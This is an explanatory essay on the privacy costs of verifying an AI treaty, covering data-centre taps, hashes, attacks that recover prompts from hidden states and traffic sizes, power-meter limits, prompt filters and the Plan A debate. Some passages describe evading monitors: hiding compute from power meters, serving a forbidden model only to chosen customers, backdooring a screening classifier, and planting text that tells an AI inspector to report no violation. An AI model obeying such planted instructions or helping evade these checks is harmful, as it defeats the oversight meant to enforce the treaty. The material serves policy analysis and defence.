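The location of the site where inspectors rerun requests would affect privacy as much as its hardware. With a sealed room in every data centre, no prompt has to leave the data centre, even encrypted, but the parties have many rooms to guard, and one failure could expose users. A single shared building is easier to guard, but prompts have to travel to it. If it were in another country, the rules on transferring personal data would apply, and an intelligence agency would probably refuse to send anything. A shared building in each country would avoid exporting the prompts, as long as foreign staff could not read them.

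### What Amodo Design is building

Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree that a first working system should contain devices, separate from the chips, that companies can add to existing data centres, and a cluster for checking records, with strict limits on what can leave it. Amodo Design, a British hardware engineering company, is one of the firms trying to build such a system.

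Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps. Amodo wants the parties to define a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while model weights, training data and customers' data stay hidden. It expects such systems to develop step by step, alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

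Amodo's published work so far covers separate parts of such a system. It has compared types of tap for signal loss, reliability and delay, and Cankaya reports that it is investigating whether passive optical splitters can work at the speeds of the links between AI chips. If they can't, taps may be practical only on the slower cables that lead out of the data centre. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual trays of chips. Its success supports the idea that large training runs could be blocked, and inference allowed, without any access to prompts.

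Amodo has also begun to test memory wipes, which fill a machine with random data and then query it to show that it stores nothing else. A host-controlled machine would need this wipe before each series of reruns. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in disks takes hours. That delay is acceptable for a few machines doing reruns, but expensive for thousands serving customers.

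### Withholding or replacing sensitive records

A state might accept reruns more readily if it could exempt its most sensitive prompts. But reruns would not detect a forbidden model that answered only exempt requests, however many of the other requests inspectors sampled. If the state could exempt 5% of a billion daily requests, such a model could answer 50 million a day.

The treaty could instead let the host state withdraw a few records after the inspectors have chosen them, but the host would withdraw the false records first. Suppose inspectors choose 1,000 records a day and the host may withdraw ten. If a forbidden model answers 0.1% of requests, the sample would contain about one false record a day, and the host could almost always remove it. Without withdrawals, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching the model within three days. If the forbidden model answered 1% of requests,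 the sample would contain more than ten false records on about four days in ten, and the host could not hide them all.

It would be safer to make the host label a request as sensitive when the tap sends the hash, before anyone knows which records the inspectors will choose. The treaty could cap the number of labels and require that labelled records go to a host-controlled machine and the rest to the sealed room. The inspectors would learn less about the labelled requests, but the host could not use the label to escape checks altogether.

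Replacing words in a record to hide what a user wrote would make the rerun fail. Inspectors could instead write their own harmless prompts, send them through ordinary accounts and later rerun only those, so no user's text would enter the machine used for the rerun. If a forbidden model answered a random 1% of requests and the provider could not recognise the inspectors' prompts, rerunning 300 of them would detect the model with 95% probability.

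A provider could evade this test by giving the forbidden model only to selected customers, since the inspectors would not be among them. On a classified network, officials of the inspected state would have to submit the test prompts, and they could warn the operator.

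## What do records without text still reveal?

Inspectors who never read a prompt would still collect some data about users' requests, such as hashes, fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, message sizes, power readings or billing data. Some of this data can reveal what a user wrote or what an agency is doing, depending on how detailed it is and what else the inspector knows. Negotiators might overlook this risk because the data contains no words.

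### Hashes of guessable prompts

Suppose the woman asks only "Can lamotrigine cause irritability?", naming her brother's epilepsy drug, and the provider sends inspectors a plain hash of the question. To find out what she asked, they can fill in "Can [drug] cause [symptom]?" with 2,000 drugs and 500 symptoms, then hash the one million versions until one matches. A single graphics chip can compute a billion hashes a second, so it can try every version in a thousandth of a second. It could try a billion candidates in one second.

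Long texts are safer only if nobody else has a copy. If the provider hashes attached files separately, a navy can hash its own internal reports and look for matches in the records of a foreign intelligence agency's prompts. Any matches would show which reports the agency has obtained.

The secret random number in a commitment prevents both kinds of guessing. With 128 random bits, each guessed text has about 3.4×10^38 possible hashes, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10^22 years. Each number takes 16 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes a day for 100 million requests. The provider needs a new number for every record. If it reused one, identical prompts would have identical hashes, and opening a single record would expose all the others to guessing. Once the provider deletes the number along with the text, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

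### Recovering text from a model's internal numbers

A hidden state is the list of intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token in each layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the standard type of language model, two different prompts practically never lead to the same final hidden state, even though these lists look like noise to a person.

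Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a program that recovers the prompt from the stored states. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the program can identify the tokens in order by checking which candidate produces the stored state. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens from compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The program needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. They leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

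Later work confirms the risk, at least for small models. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method on GPT-2. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search that considered more candidates. The method made most of its errors on common function words and almost perfectly recovered the words that carry content. An attempt that fails to recover the exact prompt might therefore still reveal the name of a drug. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy in most settings, including with newer models, and finds that early layers leak more than later ones.

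Scrambling the numbers may not be enough to protect prompts. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), Luo and colleagues showed that the caches providers keep for follow-up questions can reveal users' input, and proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which they said reduced attempts at recovery to random noise. Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026). In tests on eleven models and 3,000 real user prompts, they recovered all the tokens in each block of the cache, though not their order. A language model then arranged the tokens into text close in meaning to the original.

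The attacker in this scenario can read the stored cache, knows the model's weights and can submit prompts under the same secret settings as the victim. A data centre's operator might meet these conditions. Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary encryption instead of scrambling.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing hidden states is effectively storing the user's exact text and should carry the same data protection duties. A treaty should therefore treat a request for full hidden states as a request for prompts.

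### Are compressed fingerprints small enough?

The fingerprints proposed for checking a model are much smaller than hidden states. Activation-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, reduces at least 4,096 numbers per token to between two and 32. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits. Even the smallest of these fingerprints, two 16-bit numbers, holds 32 bits, so it has room to identify a token unless rounding errors blur it too much. *TOPLOC* stores about 64 bits per token on average.

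Anyone who can use a fingerprint to check a model can also use it to check a guess about the text, by running the guess through the model and comparing the result with the fingerprint. If every token of the prompt has its own fingerprint, the verifier could guess one token at a time. With one fingerprint for every 32 tokens, as in *TOPLOC*, the verifier would have to guess all 32 together, from about 10^163 combinations. But if it already knew everything except a name or a dose, it would have to try only a few combinations.

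Activation-DiFR fingerprints may in one respect make a prompt easier to guess than plain hashes do. A nearly correct guess of the prompt produces a completely different hash, but Karvonen and colleagues use compression that roughly preserves distances, so a guesser might be able to tell which guesses are closer. It is an open question how much of a real prompt anyone could recover this way, and the results for full hidden states do not answer it.

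Saving fingerprints for only some tokens reduces the risk. Karvonen and colleagues needed well under one byte per token on average in the easier tests, less than half of the 17 bits that identify a token. But they needed 7.25 bytes, or 58 bits, in a harder test where the provider and the verifier used different GPUs.

It would be safer to give inspectors only a commitment to the fingerprint and to open that commitment inside the sealed machine that reruns the request. A foreign inspectorate without the model's weights could not test guesses against the fingerprint anyway, but this protection disappears if anyone can download the weights.

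### Message sizes and timing

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so someone watching the network sees a series of sizes and pauses. *Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, tested whether this series reveals a conversation's topic.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from the encrypted answers and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. A program's score, out of 100%, rose when it found the target conversations and fell when it raised false alarms. The best program scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models,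 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and 71%, the lowest score, for one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without any false alarms. This projection is fragile because it extrapolates from a much smaller test. If a program wrongly flagged one of the 11,716 unrelated questions and found 20% of the target conversations, only about one in five of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, but they found that accuracy improved with more training data.

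McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI released fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques. Sending five tokens at a time and inserting fake messages had similarly modest effects on one of the most exposed models, and the fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic.

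A treaty could make this kind of surveillance much easier. An eavesdropper in a café sees a few users' traffic, but inspectors with a tap on a data centre's cable could record the size and time of every message for years. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would avoid this if it sent its hashes at fixed intervals.

Even the total length of an answer can reveal something about the text. McDonald and Bar Or cite research by Zhang and others, who inferred the language of a translation from the number of tokens the model produced.

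### Power and bandwidth readings

A power meter on a data centre's supply is far too coarse to reveal a prompt. If the site draws 5 megawatts and one answer keeps a 400-watt chip busy for ten seconds, that answer accounts for 0.008% of the reading during those seconds. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this coarseness can be an advantage where companies worry about commercial secrets.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a power meter is weak evidence against hidden computing, even if the meter is accurate and the declared work took place. The energy a chip needs per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work, keeping the total consistent with the declared work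 alone.

They calculate β, the most hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared number format:

β = the smaller of h × (r_max − r_min)/c + b and 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity the declared work uses, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, c is the least energy a hidden operation needs, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the remaining capacity, doubled because the hidden work can use a format that runs twice as fast. On Nvidia's A100, an older GPU, r_max was 2.19 picojoules, r_min was 1.10, c was 0.51 and b was about 0.26. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both expressions give 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

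This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy, the dishonest ones hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors could do better by combining the meter with other evidence. Rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy use would lower the limit to 0.34, but only if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without it, the limit stays at about 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work resembles the parts of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured. They have not shown that this figure applies to a whole data centre, but if it did, about 590 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed in one with 10,000 chips.

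Physical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies that classified workloads using the chips' own counters and telemetry. They also cite one in which such classifiers became less accurate when the operator disguised the work. Classification from outside measurements is at an early stage. At the workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented initial work on recognising broad types of workload from power use without leaking secrets.

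More detailed readings are more intrusive. Researchers have worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a GPU, which would expose a trade secret. On the A100, energy use varied by a factor of nearly two depending on the numbers the chip multiplied. The extremes came from artificial test data, so this doesn't show that anyone could read a prompt from a power cable, but it is a reason to keep precise sensors away from individual chips. The formula for β uses only total energy, so inspectors could receive one figure a day without weakening that check, but they would lose the pattern over time that might help them distinguish training from inference.

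The same applies to bandwidth. An hourly total of one gigabyte on a link could be 250,000 answers of four kilobytes each, and it reveals almost nothing about any of them. A reading for every message would give inspectors the same data that McDonald and Bar Or's eavesdropper has. If the treaty limits the speed of links between groups of chips, inspectors can check the limit itself and may not need any traffic readings.

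### When a customer code becomes a diary

Suppose a provider gives inspectors a log with the time and length of each request and a code for each customer. Customer 4417 is the crisis unit of a foreign ministry. On ordinary weekdays it sends about 40 prompts of 2,000 tokens between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, and none on a day in February that is a public holiday in only one country. Then, one Saturday night, two days before that country's government expels an ambassador, it sends 300 prompts of 30,000 tokens each and gets short answers.

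The working hours and the holiday suggest which country it is. Long prompts with short answers suggest that staff were searching a large set of documents, and the date suggests why. After this one event, an inspector can attribute every other entry under the code to the crisis unit, and could treat the next busy Saturday night as an early warning of another crisis.

Data protection law would not help the ministry much, because the code stands for an office and may not identify any person to the inspector. The ministry would have to rely on the treaty to limit the data. Daley's filterability requirement would cover inferences like these.

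Giving each customer a new code every day would make it harder to link one day's records to the next, but the busy Saturday would still show. Hourly totals for all customers combined would hide the unit among other users and still help inspectors account for the provider's computing. But inspectors could not tell from these totals whether they had sampled every customer's requests, which matters if the provider gives a forbidden model only to selected customers. The sealed machine could check this and release only the result.

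Totals do not hide activity on a classified network that serves a single agency, because the total is that agency's own activity. The agency could hide its busy periods by filling idle time with dummy requests. If its average load is 40% of its peak, running at the peak all the time would take 2.5 times as much computing. The dummy requests would also smooth out the power readings.

| Data | Use to an inspector | What they can reveal | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
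|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes | Detecting records that someone altered later | Whether a guessed prompt or a known file is the real one | A new secret random number for each record | 16 bytes a record, which the provider must keep until the check |
| Full hidden states and caches | Detailed evidence of which model ran | Potentially the whole text, to someone with the weights | Encryption and early deletion | Managing keys, and doing any check inside a sealed machine |
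| Compressed fingerprints | Detecting a wrong model from a few tokens | Possibly whether a guess is right | Commitments that only the sealed machine opens | Inspectors depend on that machine |
| Message sizes and times | Checking that the log is complete | The topic of a conversation or the language of an answer | Padding and a fixed schedule | More traffic and slower answers |
| Power readings | A rough limit on hidden computing | Busy periods and, close to the chip, the model's design | One energy total a day | Less evidence about the type of work |
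| Bandwidth readings | Distinguishing training from inference | Busy periods, or topics if readings cover single messages | Hourly totals, or a speed limit without readings | Inspectors may miss short bursts, or must check that the limit stays in place |
| Account, time and length | Accounting for computing and sampling all customers | An agency's identity, routine and crises | Totals for all customers, or dummy requests where there is only one | Weaker checks on selected customers, or up to 2.5 times the computing in the example |

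## If a treaty restricts uses, can software screen prompts so that no person reads them?

An approved model can still help someone design a pathogen. Enforcing a treaty that forbids this requires checking what people ask, which no hash, certificate or power reading reveals. Random samples don't help much, because forbidden requests may be very rare. If a provider answered a billion requests a day and 100 of them broke the rule, inspectors who examined one request in a million would find a forbidden one, on average, about once every 27 years. Finding such requests therefore requires examining every request, which only software can do. Users' privacy then depends on how often the software passes text to a person and on who decides what it looks for.

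### A filter that every request must pass

Gloria Z describes a design in which safety classifiers inside protected hardware check every input. Flagged text goes to a second private system, which makes the moderation decision and has its own privacy rules. Inspectors can use attestation to confirm that the classifiers are part of the approved software.

Suppose a doctor asks how nerve agents block an enzyme, because she treats farm workers poisoned by pesticides that act the same way. The classifier flags her question. The second system checks the whole conversation, identifies a medical purpose and lets the model answer. If it misjudges her purpose, the model refuses. Either way, the software can add one to a daily count and delete the text, so no person reads it.

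If a treaty is meant only to prevent a use, it can be enough for the software to refuse flagged prompts. Punishing users requires keeping the flagged text and identifying the account, which is much more intrusive. Even prevention may require keeping some text for days or weeks, so that the software can detect users who keep rephrasing a refused question.

The parties would negotiate the forbidden categories, but a classifier needs more than a phrase such as "assistance with enhancing pathogens". Engineers have to turn the phrase into thousands of examples and set a threshold for flagging prompts, and those choices determine whether a doctor's question about a pathogen gets answered. Publishing all the examples would show evaders what to avoid, so some of this work would probably stay secret.

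That secrecy makes a later change of purpose harder to notice. Any new version of the filter changes the measurements in the attestation, so outsiders can see that it was updated. But a classifier is a file of weights, and if a government retrained it to flag people organising a strike, the update would look like a routine improvement. The treaty could require both sides to sign each version. It could also have an independent body test each version on a fixed set of lawful prompts about protests, religion and journalism, and publish how many it flags. The test would expose a broad expansion, but probably not a filter that looks for one person's name. The signing requirement would not prevent an expansion that both governments wanted.

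### What one false alarm in 10,000 means

With a billion requests a day, a filter that wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000 produces 100,000 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are genuine is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)

In the formula, p is the share of requests that are forbidden, s is the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, and a is the false alarm rate. If there are 100 forbidden requests a day and the filter catches 90 of them, only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. The table assumes that each reviewer takes three minutes per alarm and works eight hours a day.

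| False alarm rate | Innocent requests flagged a day | Genuine share of alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 11,000 | About 6,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 | About 630 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 |

A low false alarm rate per request can still affect many people. Someone who makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year. If one request in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, that person has about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people such as vaccine researchers, security engineers and novelists who write about terrorism.

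A second automatic check could reduce the number of requests that people have to read. If it cleared 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and kept 90% of the genuine ones, reviewers would see about 100 innocent requests and 81 forbidden ones a day. But two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, since both would flag the doctor's question. If the second check cleared only nine in ten false alarms, reviewers would still receive 10,000 innocent requests a day. They would also not see the 19 forbidden requests that one of the checks had missed.

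If a filter wrongly flags a doctor's prompt and refuses it, she loses some time. If the filter also sends her conversation to a foreign inspector, it breaches her patients' confidentiality. An error rate that is acceptable for a filter that only blocks requests may therefore be too high for one that reports them.

### Summaries of groups of conversations

Another approach is Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in December 2024 to learn how people use its models without having staff read individual conversations. It works in four steps.

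1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another model checks the summaries for private information before an analyst sees them.

The woman's question about her brother's epilepsy drug would appear only as part of a group such as "questions about side effects of medicines". Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the distribution of topics with about 94% accuracy. To test privacy, Anthropic had a model grade the output of each step on a five-point scale, and private details became rarer with each step. This test measures only private details stated openly in the output, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker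 could extract.

Later work addressed this weakness. A 2026 attack called Cliopatra planted specially written conversations so that the system would group them with a target's conversation and reveal details in the summary. On artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in 39% of cases. Google researchers had already proposed a version called Urania (2025) with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy. It requires that, for any possible output o,

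P(o with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(o without it)

With ε = 0.1, including the woman's conversation changes the probability of any summary by a factor of at most about 1.1. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If a foreign ministry's crisis unit has 300 conversations in a weekend, the limit becomes e^30, or about 10^13, which is too large to protect the unit in practice. Clio's minimum group size wouldn't hide the unit either if enough officials asked about the same crisis from separate accounts.

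Group summaries suit bans on large-scale activity. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, and inspectors might find a disinformation campaign in the same way. But the 100 requests about pathogens would probably fall below the minimum group size.

The groups emerge from the data, so nobody has to choose forbidden categories in advance. The important choices are the minimum group size and the question that the model answers about each conversation in the first step. No prompt goes to review by default, but Anthropic let authorised staff trace groups back to accounts in safety investigations. A treaty would have to forbid this or require a court's approval. Changing only the model's question, from "What task does the user want done?" to "Which politicians does the user criticise?", would turn the system into a survey of political opinion. The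 question is written in ordinary language, so anyone could notice the change if the treaty made the operator publish it as part of the measured software.

### An AI inspector that both sides trust

An AI inspector would read complete records in a sealed room and return a short verdict. Shumailov and colleagues proposed the general idea in 2025. Two parties who won't show each other their data give it to a model they both trust, which keeps no memory and may release only certain kinds of output. One possible goal of Cankaya's verification system is to check that models aren't used for anything on an agreed blacklist.

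Such an inspector can judge things that a filter misses. An AI agent that works for a week on a laboratory protocol may never produce a suspicious message, but its whole record may show what the protocol is for. If the inspector can answer only "no violation", "violation" or "uncertain", each verdict reveals at most about 1.6 bits of information about the record. A verdict of "no violation" on a record from the intelligence analyst who asked about the submarine base would tell a foreign government almost nothing.

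The difficulty is agreeing on the model that screens the prompts. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A state that supplied the screening model could make it approve any record that contained a secret phrase. Using one model from each side doesn't solve this. If both models must flag a violation, the inspected state can design its model never to flag one. If one flag is enough, the other state can have its model flag any record its government wants to see. The parties would have to train a model together from data they had both examined, or add a third model from a state they both trusted.

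An operator could also hide instructions to the inspecting software in its own records, such as a sentence asking the software to report no violation. Each side could measure how often this works by secretly inserting test records with known answers, but these tests would not reveal a backdoor in the software that responds only to a secret phrase.

For this method, the treaty would fix the forbidden uses as written questions, and a joint commission would have to approve any change. After a verdict of "violation", the accused state has the text, but the accuser has only the verdict and can't show its allies any evidence. A small panel with members from both sides might have to read that one record in the sealed room, so some human reading would remain. Changing the purpose later is easier than with a filter, since it takes one new sentence and no retraining. The change is also easier to notice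 if the questions are public and the machine accepts only questions that both sides have signed.

### What AI 2040: Plan A demands

In July 2026, *AI 2040*, a treaty proposal from the AI Futures Project, started a public argument about this kind of monitoring. Semafor's *View* describes the AI Futures Project as a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the proposal's scenario, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify the slowdown. This delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the project, the US could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at declared sites where it could audit their activities, and China would have similar knowledge of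 American chips.

The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* sorts inference into three levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI that does AI research | Prompts and reasoning enter an internal database at the research data centre, and anyone may request items for publication |
| High | Building robots or chip-making equipment, and research relevant to engineered pandemics | The operator must log the AI's work, and guards carry the logs to a research data centre for safety researchers |
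| Lower | Chatbots, and most work in medicine, law and architecture | The operator may use zero data retention, but refusals and misuse classifiers still apply |

At the lower level, only models behind the frontier may run with true zero retention. The woman could therefore ask an older model about her brother's drug without leaving a record, but perhaps not the best model available. Safety researchers also receive some of the lower-risk records that operators do store.

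The plan's preferred policy, "total research transparency", mainly concerns developers and does not cover users' ordinary conversations. Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be published, while weights and much of the training data would stay secret. The project also describes alternatives, including one in which American and Chinese auditors inspect research inside a secure area and approve redacted reports. In discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the plan's authors wrote that total research transparency is not essential and that looser versions would also fit the plan.

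### Surveillance or ordinary regulation?

Critics argue that the plan would build a surveillance system regardless of intent. To verify what the chips do, governments would install taps that could give them access to readable text. If most of the economy and much of private life comes to depend on AI, those taps would cover nearly everything. The plan also bans new open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running a future model on their own machines or through a small company that specialises in privacy.

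One critic calculated that very little use would go unlogged. By his account, the plan limits true zero retention to computing equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, a weaker "probabilistic" version to 100 million, and inference without zero retention to 100 billion. If all three limits were reached, about one-millionth of the computing would serve users with true zero retention. He also objected that the plan has elaborate deterrents against leaving the agreement on chips but nothing comparable against dropping zero retention, so two governments could keep the monitoring and abandon the privacy rules.

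In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who said Plan A's proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepted that the plan has anti-authoritarian intentions but considered its proposals profoundly authoritarian.

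Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules on chips resemble ordinary regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them, and data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts and prove what code they run. The rules would cover chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000, but not today's phones and laptops. He expects the rules to annoy a few large companies and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He concedes that the ban on new open-weight models would reduce freedom.

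Alexander's comparison works well for factories and data centres, since none of the rules in that list requires anyone to store a user's prompt. But medicines are also regulated at the pharmacy. As he mentions, pharmacies enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can search. The critics fear the plan's logs of high-risk work, which are more like that database than a factory inspection.

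One defender of the plan argued that the American government can already, in theory, monitor conversations with models that run on companies' servers. A critic answered that the government now needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing and has to ask a company for existing records, a step that access through hardware would remove. The defender also expected providers to compete on privacy once they could no longer compete on secret algorithms, and European governments to audit one another's access before trusting a shared service with state secrets. Those audits might also help ordinary users, but only if the governments let the public use the protected service.

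In reply to the critic who raised the limits on zero retention, one of the plan's authors wrote that it would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of inference under zero retention. This considerable concession suggests that the central bargain, in which each side knows where the other's chips are and what they are used to train, doesn't depend on storing most people's conversations.

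Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the two camps mainly disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive soon. Zvi agrees, and argues that people who expect it will accept sacrifices that others find absurd. This disagreement explains much of the anger, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 can still ask which sacrifices would improve safety. For privacy, the main question is whether a rule covers chips and models or what people ask. Alexander defends rules about chips and models, while the critics mostly attack what would follow from rules about what people ask. The plan includes both kinds. Its limits on training could largely be enforced without users' text, but enforcing its rules on pandemic research and robot building would require that text.

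### Europe's dispute over scanning private messages

The European Union has argued since 2020 about whether messaging services may search private messages for child sexual abuse material. A temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, in force from August 2021, let services scan voluntarily. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order services to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. The Council's own lawyers warned in 2023 that such orders might compromise the essence of the right to private life. The European Parliament wanted to limit the orders to suspects and exclude encrypted services. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning from its position and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent. In March 2026 Parliament voted against another extension of the exemption, which expired on 3 April with the permanent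 law still under negotiation.

The evidence on errors is patchy. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports in 2024, mostly from American companies through a US clearing house, and found that 99,375 of them (48.3%) described nothing criminal under German law. Some of these cases may reflect differences between American and German law. Of the 4,192 reports that Irish police received in 2020, about 20% contained actual abuse material and 11% were false alarms, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. These percentages are shares of the reports police received, rather than of all the messages scanned. Services scan billions of messages, so a filter that wrongly flags a tiny share of them can still send the police thousands of useless reports. The Commission concluded in 2023 that the available data were insufficient to judge whether the scanning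 was proportionate.

A treaty filter would have a harder task than most scanning for child abuse. Much abuse material is already known, so software can compare an image's fingerprint with a list. No list can contain every question about designing a pathogen, so a treaty filter would have to judge what prompts mean, as software does when it looks for adults grooming children in chats. Of the kinds of scanning debated in Europe, detecting grooming is the least reliable.

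In other respects the comparison overstates the intrusion. A message between two people can stay encrypted until it reaches the recipient, and scanning intrudes on that exchange. A model has to process the prompt in readable form anyway, and many providers already check prompts for misuse. A model can also refuse a request without reporting anyone, whereas the European system exists partly to send reports to the police. The comparison is much closer if a treaty requires flagged prompts to leave the machine. Providers would then be searching everyone's text on a government's orders, which the Council gave up trying to impose on messaging services after more than three years of negotiation.
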